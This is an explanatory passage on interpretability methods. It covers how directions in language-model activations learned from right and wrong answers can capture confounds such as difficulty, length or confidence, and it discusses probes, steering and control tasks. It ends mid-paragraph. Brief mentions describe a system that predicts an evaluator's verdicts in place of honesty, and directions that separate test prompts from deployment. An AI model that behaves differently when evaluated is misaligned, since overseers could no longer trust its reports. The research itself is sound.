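# What activation directions learned from successes and failures represent: the intended behaviour or a confound

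## What an outcome-labelled direction is

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each new token, it computes long lists of numbers that make up its internal state, and researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In one popular method, they sort the model's own answers into right and wrong, average the internal numbers for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. Papers tend to name this direction after what researchers hope it captures, such as "correctness" or "reasoning". *Outcome-labelled direction* is a more cautious name, because the answers are labelled only as successes or failures.

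Such a direction takes little compute to find, and it might be used to flag answers that are probably wrong or to make the model right more often. Being useful in either way doesn't guarantee that the direction represents correctness. Right answers differ from wrong ones in many other ways, and the subtraction can pick up any of these differences.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

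Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their common design. The model first replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds its output to the vector at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The vector at each position has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

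In each layer, attention heads work in parallel to copy information between token positions. A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position. Most researchers take it from the residual stream, though some use the output of a single attention head, which is much shorter (often 64 or 128 numbers). Attention heads take input only from the current and earlier positions, so an activation can't depend on later text. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can add a vector too, and later layers will process it as they would any layer's output.

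### From graded answers to a direction

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, followed the recipe in about its plainest form. They gave six open models questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. Then they let the model answer, always taking its most probable next token, and graded the answer against the reference. Each question thus supplied one activation and one label. Write μ₊ for the average activation of the questions the model got right and μ₋ for the average of those it got wrong. The direction is the *mean difference*:

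v = μ₊ − μ₋

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ gives a unit vector that points in the same direction. To choose the layer, the team set aside 10,000 questions, repeated the calculation at every second layer (every fourth in the larger models), and kept the layer where the two groups separated best.

To score a new activation h, they measured how far along the direction it lies, counting from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

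score(h) = (h − μ) · v / ‖v‖

In a made-up example with two numbers per activation, the successes average (4, 2) and the failures average (1, −2). Then v is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). An activation of (2.5, 5) scores 4, which is further to the success side than the successes' average, which scores 2.5. Moving an activation any distance at right angles to v doesn't change its score.

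AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well such scores separate the groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means every success scores higher than every failure. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it needs no cut-off between "probably right" and "probably wrong", but it also doesn't show why the successes rank higher.

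### Probes give a different direction

Many papers train a *probe* instead. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, most often by logistic regression, which fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out high for the successes and low for the failures. The weight vector is a direction too, and researchers often treat it as interchangeable with the mean difference. It isn't. The mean difference depends only on where the two averages lie. A trained probe also takes account of the spread around them, and it plays down directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

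Suppose that in the made-up case the two numbers vary independently within each group, and the second has four times the variance of the first. The textbook correction, linear discriminant analysis, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, which turns (3, 4) into a multiple of (3, 1). The best separating direction therefore leans towards the first number, although the mean difference leans towards the second. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue that logistic regression can miss a feature's direction in this way even when nothing confounds the data. If another feature varies along a line that is not perpendicular to that direction, the probe tilts to avoid the interference.

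The weight vector also depends on the settings of the fit. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a logistic-regression probe for true and false statements had a training accuracy between 0.98 and 1 regardless of the strength of regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small. The paper still excluded this probe from its main analysis because the probe's direction changes with the regularisation strength, which the experimenter picks arbitrarily. Two probes can agree on nearly every example and still point in different directions, which makes it hard to say what "the" direction represents.

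### Steering, and where the method came from

A direction can also serve to change the model's behaviour. *Steering* adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. In the made-up case, adding five units of the normalised direction, (0.6, 0.8), to the average failure, (1, −2), gives the average success, (4, 2). The model may still not behave as it does when it succeeds, because the average success is a single point, and the activations of real successes also vary in directions perpendicular to v.

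The method of computing a mean difference from labelled examples and adding it to activations during generation comes largely from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers, for a total of 5,918 question-answer pairs. They trained a probe on each attention head's output at the last token of each pair, ranked the heads by probe accuracy and steered only the best of them (48 in their preferred setting). At each new token they added α·σ·θ to the output of each chosen head, where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the size of the shift in standard deviations. They tried both the probe's weight vector and the mean difference for θ, and kept the mean difference because it steered better.

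However, the model had not written those answers, so the labels recorded whether a supplied text was true, not whether the model would have answered the question correctly. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses the same mean difference and steering formula but takes its labels from the model's own attempts at mathematics problems, which makes the direction outcome-labelled.

### Who decides the label

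In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of the other approach, in which the experimenter builds the contrast by hand. (The 2024 conference version lists the first author as Rimsky and is often cited under that name.) The researchers use multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite. For example, one question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents to the change. The researchers run the model on each question twice, appending the letter of one answer and then the letter of the other. They take the difference between the activations at the two letters and average these differences over all the questions.

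Everything before the final letter is identical within a pair, so the subtraction removes it, or "cancels whatever the pair shares" (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). But the letter differs along with the behaviour, and Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always tell activations on "A" from activations on "B". This difference averages away if the desired answer is A about as often as B; otherwise, some of it stays in the vector. Less closely matched pairs leave more unrelated differences in the vector. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) list length, syntax, shared vocabulary and answer format among the common differences between positive and negative prompts, and warn that the vector may encode them.

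With outcome labels, the experimenter picks the questions and the grading rule, then sees which answers are right. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to define good reasoning or write examples of it, which Dutta and colleagues present as the advantage of their method. But outcome labels also leave other differences between successes and failures uncontrolled. For example, the two usually come from different questions.

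Difficulty is the most obvious rival explanation. Models get easy questions right more often, so the direction may separate easy questions from hard ones. Length is another, because right and wrong answers often differ in length, and the direction may track how much the model has written or is about to write. A third is confidence. A model tends to be more confident in its right answers, so the direction may track confidence, which can be just as high when the model is wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say their own direction may do this, because some models answered "I don't know" without having been told they could, mainly on questions with low scores.

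Some designs fall in between. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a success and a failure on the same problem, which controls for difficulty. But the success comes from a strong prompt and the failure from a weak one, so each pair differs in prompt as well as outcome.

### Where in the text to read

An activation belongs to a particular token, and the choice of token limits what the direction can contain. At the *last prompt token*, where both Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues read activations, the model has processed the question but written nothing. The activation can carry the question's topic and apparent difficulty, some estimate of whether the model can answer it, and perhaps a plan for how to begin, but not a mistake the model has yet to make. If the model samples one right and one wrong answer to the same question,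 both have the same activation at this token and receive the same score. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, object to using this token for this reason. A direction can separate right from wrong answers here only through differences between questions.

Readings taken *during the reasoning* can reflect the steps written so far, including any errors, as well as the style of the reasoning and how far it has progressed. They can also reflect the answer itself if the model has already stated it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) guards against this by reading only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in responses that have not yet stated an answer.

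In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on a number puzzle in which it can backtrack. They labelled each point in the working by whether the target was still reachable without backtracking, and separately by whether the final answer was correct. These labels can disagree at the same token, because a model that can no longer reach the target on its current path can backtrack and still finish correctly. A paper that reports a direction for "being on the right track" may have used either label.

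The *final answer token* is the last token of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The activation here can draw on the question, the working and the chosen answer, and Orgad and colleagues found that errors were easiest to detect at this point. The extra information also means there are more things the direction could represent. For example, the model may already have formed something like a judgement of its own answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) measures this *self-judgement* by asking the model in a separate turn whether it believes its answer is correct. The study takes activations only from the original answer, so it can compare how well the two labels, correct and judged correct, explain the same vectors.

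### Three questions about one vector

A researcher can test whether the direction predicts success by measuring its AUROC on new questions, and for many models and tasks it does.

A high AUROC does little to show which property an outcome-labelled direction represents, because a direction for difficulty or confidence would also predict success. To tell these properties apart, someone has to find or construct cases in which they don't vary together, such as a right and a wrong answer to the same question, or a wrong answer that the model is sure of.

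Only an intervention can show whether the model's behaviour depends on the direction, either steering along it or deleting it from the activations and watching what changes. Dutta and colleagues point out that a mean difference exists for every attention head, whether or not that head influences the answer. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), one direction in a small Qwen model carried statistically significant information about the label, but removing it did not change the behaviour. Conversely, steering along a vector may raise accuracy by getting the model to write out its working, and that vector could represent a habit of writing things out, with no information about whether any particular answer is correct.

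## How a confound enters a difference of means

The method only averages and subtracts, so we can work out exactly how a confound changes the result in a few lines of algebra. We model each activation as a sum of contributions from several hidden sources, plus noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the version of this model that neuroscientists use for brain recordings. In a language model, the sources could be properties of an attempt, such as how easy the question is, whether the model checks its work and how long the answer is.

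Write sₖ for the amount of property k in an attempt, and aₖ for the vector that one unit of that property adds to the activation. Then

h = b + s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + ε

where b is the same for every attempt and ε is whatever the listed properties leave unexplained. Averaging over the successes replaces each sₖ with its average among the successes, and likewise for the failures. Subtracting one average from the other cancels b. If ε has the same average in both groups, it cancels too, which leaves

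v = μ₊ − μ₋ = Δ₁a₁ + Δ₂a₂ + …

Here Δₖ, the gap in property k, is the property's average among the successes minus its average among the failures. Each property contributes to the mean difference v along its own direction aₖ, in proportion to its gap. A property that is equally common in both groups therefore contributes nothing, however strongly the model represents it. Any property with a gap contributes, whatever the reason for the gap and whether or not it is the property the researcher had in mind. The contribution also scales with the length of aₖ, so a property with a small gap can still dominate v if activations shift a lot with it.

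The formula rests on two assumptions. One is additivity, which means that the contribution of one property doesn't depend on the others. If checking the work shifts activations differently on easy and hard questions, the sum needs another term for the combination of checking and difficulty, with its own direction and gap. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* includes such a term when it splits activations into a correctness part and a self-judgement part.

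Linearity means that twice as much of a property shifts the activation twice as far. Yes-or-no properties always satisfy this, but a property like length may not. If activations shift with the square of the length, successes and failures with the same average length can still differ along the length direction if the lengths vary more in one group. Matching the average lengths would not remove length from v in that case.

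### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to find an activation direction for a model checking its work, and collects 2,000 of the model's attempts at questions. Half the attempts are on easy questions and half are on hard ones, and the model checks its work in half of each group. Checking raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, and the success rate is 70 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones.

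| Question | Model checks its work | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 500 | 95% | 475 | 25 |
| Easy | No | 500 | 85% | 425 | 75 |
| Hard | Yes | 500 | 25% | 125 | 375 |
| Hard | No | 500 | 15% | 75 | 425 |

The model checked its work in 600 of the 1,100 successes (54.5%) and 400 of the 900 failures (44.4%), a gap of 0.101. Easy questions make up 900 of the successes (81.8%) and 100 of the failures (11.1%), a gap of 0.707, seven times as large.

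Now let checking and easiness each shift the activation by one unit, along perpendicular axes. The cosine between v and the checking axis is

0.101 / √(0.101² + 0.707²) ≈ 0.14

which is an angle of about 82 degrees. The direction is only 8 degrees away from easiness. Calling it a "checking" direction would be almost entirely wrong, even though checking really does help and is no more common on easy questions than on hard ones.

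The direction would still be a good predictor, with an AUROC of 0.88 if the activations had no noise. Easiness alone would score 0.85 and checking alone 0.55, so nearly all of the direction's performance comes from easiness.

The angle is correct only if the axes are perpendicular, and they may not be. If they were 60 degrees apart, the cosine between v and the checking axis would rise to 0.60. But it would be 0.50 even if checking were equally common in successes and failures, because the easiness axis points partly along the checking axis. Overlap between v and a known direction is therefore weak evidence that successes and failures differ in the corresponding property.

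Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, produced the same effect in a real model by planting a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the training instructions into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and in another about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. They computed each steering vector by subtracting the average activation across all concepts from the average for the target concept. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, and its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Subtracting the topic component raised the score to 0.583, so the planted topic accounts for the loss. The labels recorded which concept a text expressed rather than whether the model had succeeded, but the difference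 of means is calculated the same way for both kinds of label.

A confound can be harder to notice when the labels are outcomes. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked models whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on nearly all the entailment items and wrong on all the contradiction items. "Success minus failure" was therefore in practice "entailment minus contradiction".

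Adding this vector in a late layer, on contradiction items only, brought accuracy on them to 100%. On entailment items, the same vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500. Directly raising the score of one answer word over the other had the same effect on accuracy. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector encodes a preference for one label and doesn't repair reasoning. On their account, though, a vector that points from contradiction items to entailment items should have produced fewer "contradiction" answers, not more. Still, the drop in accuracy on entailment items, nearly all of which the model had answered correctly before, is hard to reconcile with better reasoning.

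### Comparing like with like

In the worked example, the researcher can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing successes and failures within each level. Every attempt within a level has the same difficulty, so the difficulty term is zero and each level gives a direction that lies exactly along the checking axis. On easy questions, the model checked its work in 52.8% of successes and 25% of failures, a gap of 0.278. On hard questions, it did so in 62.5% of successes and 46.9% of failures, a gap of 0.156.

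Both gaps are larger than the 0.101 from the pooled comparison. Most successes are on easy questions and most failures are on hard ones, so pooling mainly compares 52.8% with 46.9%. In this case, pooling both adds difficulty to the direction and understates checking.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) applies the same idea to confidence scores. It sorts attempts into four levels of estimated difficulty, computes the AUROC within each level that has both right and wrong attempts, and averages the results, giving more weight to levels with more right-wrong pairs. Across nine benchmarks and four models, this lowered the AUROC of the models' stated confidence from 0.765 to 0.736 and that of the paper's own method from 0.844 to 0.788. Difficulty therefore explains some, but not most, of how well these scores predict success. Because the four levels are coarse, differences in difficulty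 within a level still affect the adjusted figures.

Contrasting the model's right and wrong answers to the same question avoids that problem, because everything that depends only on the question, including its topic and difficulty, cancels in the subtraction. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) recommends such contrasts, where the data allow them, to reduce confounding by content. It computes one vector per question and averages them, so every question counts equally.

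But two answers to the same question can differ in many ways besides being right or wrong, such as length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that long solutions go wrong more often. Suppose that, at both levels of difficulty in the example, 40% of the successes and 60% of the failures are long, and that length has a unit effect along its own perpendicular axis. Averaging the directions from the two levels gives 0.217 along checking and −0.2 along length, which is about 43 degrees away from checking. That is much better than 82 degrees, but steering along it would push towards short answers almost as hard as towards checking. Comparing answers to the same question wouldn't help, because their lengths can still differ.

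### Patterns and filters

Training a probe doesn't avoid the problem. In the worked example, a linear regression of success on easiness and checking gives weights of 0.7 and 0.1, the same seven-to-one ratio as in the mean difference. Training also shifts a probe's weights to reduce interference from other features, and Haufe and colleagues show how misleading this can be with an example from brain recording.

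Suppose one sensor records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor records nothing about the signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because its reading cancels the heartbeat.

In their numerical example, two classes have average readings of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 0) and only the first channel distinguishes the classes on average. Because noise in the two channels is correlated, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the channel that is uninformative by itself. The classifier's output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone, but its weights don't show which channel contains the signal.

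Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a *filter*, which extracts a signal from the measurements. They call the vector that the signal's source adds to the measurements a *pattern*. For a single linear classifier, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the corresponding pattern, up to scale. In the numerical example, this turns (1, 2) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

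For a yes-or-no label, the mean difference is a pattern. If y is 1 for successes and 0 for failures, and p is the share of successes, then

v = Cov(h, y) / (p(1 − p))

so v contains everything in the activations that co-varies with the label. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested filters and patterns in image-recognition networks where they had planted the concepts themselves, such as timestamps on photographs of skin lesions. The patterns lay closer to the true direction of the concept in every layer they tested, while the filters separated the classes better.

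The mean difference and a probe's direction can be far apart in language models too. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared questions that Qwen3-1.7B refused to answer with questions it answered wrongly, and found that the two directions were 63 degrees apart.

A mean difference computed from outcome labels accurately represents success and everything that comes with it, including any confounds. Pahde and colleagues instead labelled their images by the concept they were looking for, so their work doesn't establish that the mean difference is the safer choice against confounds.

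A probe can sometimes do better than the mean difference. Suppose the model in the worked example checks its work on 70% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, but checking has no effect, so the success rate is 90% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones either way. The regression then gives checking a weight of zero, because checking adds no information once difficulty is known. The mean difference still tilts 22 degrees from easiness towards checking. A probe can therefore leave out a property that merely accompanies success, which the mean difference includes, but it may give weight to a property that has nothing to do with success, which the mean difference leaves out.

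### Which gaps to remove

The formula for v treats all gaps alike. Whether a researcher should remove a gap depends on why it exists, and the activations and labels alone may not be enough to determine the reason.

The difference in the target behaviour between successes and failures should stay. In the original example, checking is more common among successes because it makes the model succeed more often.

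Other properties differ between successes and failures without affecting success. Kazei gives the example of test sets that combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. Most of the recent questions name a year, so a direction for success on such a set may be little more than a direction for recent dates. Because naming a year such as 2025 doesn't make a question hard, a researcher loses nothing by removing the date component.

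Kazei's own set of 784 questions includes 153 about obscure older facts, which the model often gets wrong. By the published counts, older facts make up 60% of the questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly and 28% of the rest, a gap of 31 percentage points. Without the obscure questions, the gap would have been 36 points, so they reduce the confound only a little. Kazei's test within the older questions alone is more decisive.

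A *common cause* affects both the target and success. In the modified example, where checking has no effect on success, difficulty determines both how often the model checks and how often it succeeds. Checking then appears in 62.7% of successes and 34.4% of failures. This gap of 28 points is nearly three times the gap in the original example, where checking helped. The gap is zero within each level of difficulty, so difficulty has to be held fixed to tell whether checking helps.

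*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives a general formula for this kind of bias. If a behaviour and success both become rarer as tasks get harder, but are otherwise unrelated, looking only at correct outputs overstates how common the behaviour is. The overstatement equals the covariance between the behaviour's rate and the success rate across difficulty levels, divided by the overall success rate. In the paper's experiments, which use the number of operations in a task as a proxy for difficulty, differences between difficulty levels account for 21.9% to 42.8% of the observed gap. The paper treats this share as descriptive because the experiments did not vary difficulty while holding the other causes of success fixed.

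A *mediator* lies on the causal path from the target to success. Suppose the target is carefulness, and that a careful model writes out its working 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. Suppose also that the success rate is 90% with written working and 40% without it. If carefulness has no other effect, it raises the success rate from 50% to 80%. With equally many careful and careless attempts, 62% of successes and 29% of failures are careful, a gap of 33 points.

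Among attempts with the working written out, careful attempts make up 80% of both the successes and the failures. Among attempts without it, they make up 20% of both. The gap disappears because carefulness helps only by making written working more likely, and this comparison holds the working fixed. A researcher who missed this might wrongly conclude that carefulness was a confound.

The tables for a common cause and a mediator both show a gap in the pooled data that disappears when a third property is held fixed. Telling them apart requires knowing what causes what. Order in time often helps. The difficulty of a question is fixed before the model writes anything, so the model's approach can't affect it, but the approach does affect whether the model writes out its working.

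*Not always towards the null* defines *overadjustment*, a term from epidemiology, as adjusting for a variable in a way that increases bias. It cites a review in which about seven in ten studies of multiple risk factors had adjusted each factor for all the others. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains the problem with this. If A affects both Z and the outcome, and Z also affects the outcome, then A is a confounder when estimating the effect of Z, but Z is a mediator when estimating the effect of A. Whether to adjust for a variable therefore depends on which effect is being estimated.

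Whether answer length is a confound also depends on the target. Length is a confound if the target is whether an answer is right, but it is partly a mediator if the target is a way of reasoning that produces right answers by making the model write more steps. In that case, matching successes and failures on length will make the way of reasoning look less useful than it is.

### Is there a correctness property to find?

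So far, the target has been something the model does, and it makes sense for activations to contain a term for it. But correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, so strictly speaking an activation can't contain it. A model asked who holds an office will compute the same activations and give the same answer the day before the holder is replaced and the day after, even though the answer has gone from right to wrong.

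An outcome-labelled direction can exist even when the activations don't represent the outcome itself. In the first worked example, the activations represent only easiness and checking, yet the mean difference still has an AUROC of 0.88.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about training. Nobody explicitly trains language models to represent truth, so signals that predict it may reflect something else. The paper proposes recall, meaning whether the model is using something it has learned about the subject. A learned association between Barack Obama and Chicago can lead a model to state correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there.

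To test this, they collected answers to 12,293 factual prompts and blocked the flow of information from the subject's name. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as driven by an association. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others. Detection methods had AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69 for the association-driven errors and 0.86 to 0.93 for the others. They acknowledge that some of the similarity between association-driven errors and correct answers comes from how they defined the category, but interventions at other points in the network showed the same pattern.

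An overall AUROC would hide most of this. Only 16% of the errors are association-driven, so a detector that scores 0.6 on those and 0.9 on the others would score 0.85 overall. For the most popular subjects in the data, the share is nearly 30%.

The main reply is that a model can represent evidence about something it has no direct access to. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that reads weather reports that record temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Sunshine affects those measurements, so the AI can still make a good guess about it. Similarly, astronomers worked out where Neptune was from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope.

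A language model's activations may contain several kinds of evidence about whether its answer is right. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides this evidence into public features of the question, such as its subject area, and private states of the model, such as whether it retrieved a memory or how confident it is in its reasoning. Both can predict success, but any model could pick up the public features by reading the question. Private states are more interesting because only they would show that the model has information about its own answer that an outside observer lacks.

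On this view, a "correctness direction" could at best represent the model's evidence that its answer is correct. Such a direction would still be valuable, though many names for these directions suggest something stronger. Correctness also becomes harder to distinguish from confidence, since well-founded confidence is a summary of evidence. The important questions are whether the evidence concerns this particular answer and how often it misleads.

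The labels add another difficulty. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is always correct during training, because a system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts would receive the same feedback as an honest one. Their theorem is about training, but a direction learned from graded answers has a similar ambiguity, because wherever the grader is right, "true" and "what the grader accepts" have the same gap between successes and failures.

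They also distinguish honesty, which means reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which means saying what is true. A direction could follow the model's evidence perfectly and still give a high score to the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

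## Control tasks, shuffled labels and baselines without activations

A high score can reflect the classifier more than the activations. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and a flexible enough classifier can fit almost any labels to them. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same classifier on meaningless labels and seeing how well it does.

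### A probe that memorises

Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For their *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever that word occurred. If "dog" was labelled "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, but a probe can still do well by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

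A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have got much of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

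*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task looks nothing like language. It gives a word the same label in every context, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best model for the task just memorises each word's label. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

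The control is easier to pass when the labels mark success, because success is a property of a whole answer. Hewitt and Liang's probes labelled individual words, which recur, so the probes could memorise a word's control label in training and reuse it in the test. If no question appears in both the training and the test data, a probe cannot reuse memorised labels, and even a large probe should score near chance on the control.

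Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In one experiment that Belinkov cites, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations. Removing some of the properties that probes could detect well had little effect on the model's predictions.

### Shuffled outcome labels

For outcome labels, the usual control is to keep the activations, reassign "success" and "failure" at random, and train again. A probe that clearly beats this control has found something in the activations that goes with success, but that could be a confound rather than the intended behaviour. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the representation encodes the target property, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it that way.

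In the worked example of easy questions and checked work, the mean-difference direction has an AUROC of 0.88. With shuffled labels the AUROC would be about 0.5, so the selectivity, which is the difference between the two, would be about 0.38, even though the direction almost entirely represents easiness.

With 2,000 attempts, chance alone would typically leave a gap of about 0.0225 between the shuffled groups in either property. The real gap in checking is 0.101, 4.5 times as large, and the real gap in easiness, the confound, is 0.707, 31 times as large. Both properties therefore pass the test. Shuffling breaks the link between success and every property, including easiness, so passing doesn't show whether a direction represents checking or easiness.

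A more useful control shuffles the labels only among attempts at the same level of difficulty. Easy questions then keep their high success rate, and the control direction scores 0.85 by tracking difficulty. Selectivity drops from 0.38 to 0.03, and the lower value is a fairer measure of what the original direction adds beyond difficulty.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this kind of control for position in the text. They had a model reason step by step and saved its activation at each token. They then copied each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled the activation by whether that answer was correct. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's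 position.

They trained two kinds of control probe. One learned a random label for each position, much as Hewitt and Liang had assigned a random label to each word. The other learned the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for random position labels and 0.552 for the shuffle within positions. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532, so position explains little of the result in either model.

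Question difficulty could still explain the probe's performance. Each question contributes at most one activation at a given position, so comparing activations at the same position means comparing different questions. A probe that identified the questions on which copying usually works would outperform both controls. Mehrafarin and Konstas report no significant correlation between a probe's AUROC and the model's accuracy on the task, but they compare whole tasks, so this is weak evidence about easy and hard questions within one task.

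In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from a plain shuffle. They gave four models medical questions, each with a right or wrong answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The labels therefore describe the supplied answers, not the models' own successes. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.488 for shuffled labels. They took this as confirmation that correctness drives the signal.

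The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the real figures come from each model's best layer and the shuffled figure is an average over all layers. A bigger problem is that the model's probability of "Yes" predicted correctness as well as the probe did on Llama-3-8B, and almost as well on Qwen2.5-7B. The probe may therefore be detecting the model's verdict on the answer, and the shuffled-label control can't rule this out because shuffling would destroy that signal too.

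A probe can also pass the shuffled-label test because of a flaw in the dataset. *PARALLAX* (2026) studied detectors of hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements by a model. It traced up to 0.43 of their AUROC to *teacher forcing*, in which the model processes a supplied answer instead of writing its own. The problem affected four of six widely used datasets, and most established detectors fell to near chance once the paper controlled for it. Supplied answers can differ in style as well as truth, and a probe that detects the style will still outperform one trained on shuffled labels.

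The control also has to repeat the whole procedure. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies models that produce text by gradually removing noise, acknowledges that its test shuffled the labels but kept the scores of the already trained probe. This test measures how far a fixed ranking strays from 0.5 by chance, but not how well a newly trained probe, with a free choice of layer, could score on random labels.

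Other controls can't fail at all. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) gives the example of reading the first layer at a token that is identical in every example, where the AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. The same happens when a right and a wrong answer to one question are compared at the last prompt token. A score of 0.5 in these cases only confirms that the code works.

### Random directions

Some papers compare the learned direction with random ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for directions meant to separate test prompts from ordinary use. Random unit vectors had AUROCs of about 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the learned directions reached 0.7 or more. The paper concludes that the learned directions reflect a genuine difference between evaluation and deployment.

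Outperforming a random direction is very easy. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given direction, which is 1/64 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose a learned direction separates successes from failures by two standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.92, and that activations vary equally in all directions. A random direction would then typically separate them by 0.03 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.51. A direction for difficulty, length or topic would beat a random direction just as easily as a direction for correctness. Scaling the random directions to match the learned direction's norm doesn't change their AUROC, which depends only on rank, but it matters when they serve as a control for steering.

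### Probes trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can perform without learning its concept. They used ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. For each kind, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They ran this probe on more images without the object until it had wrongly accepted 50, then trained a new probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object.

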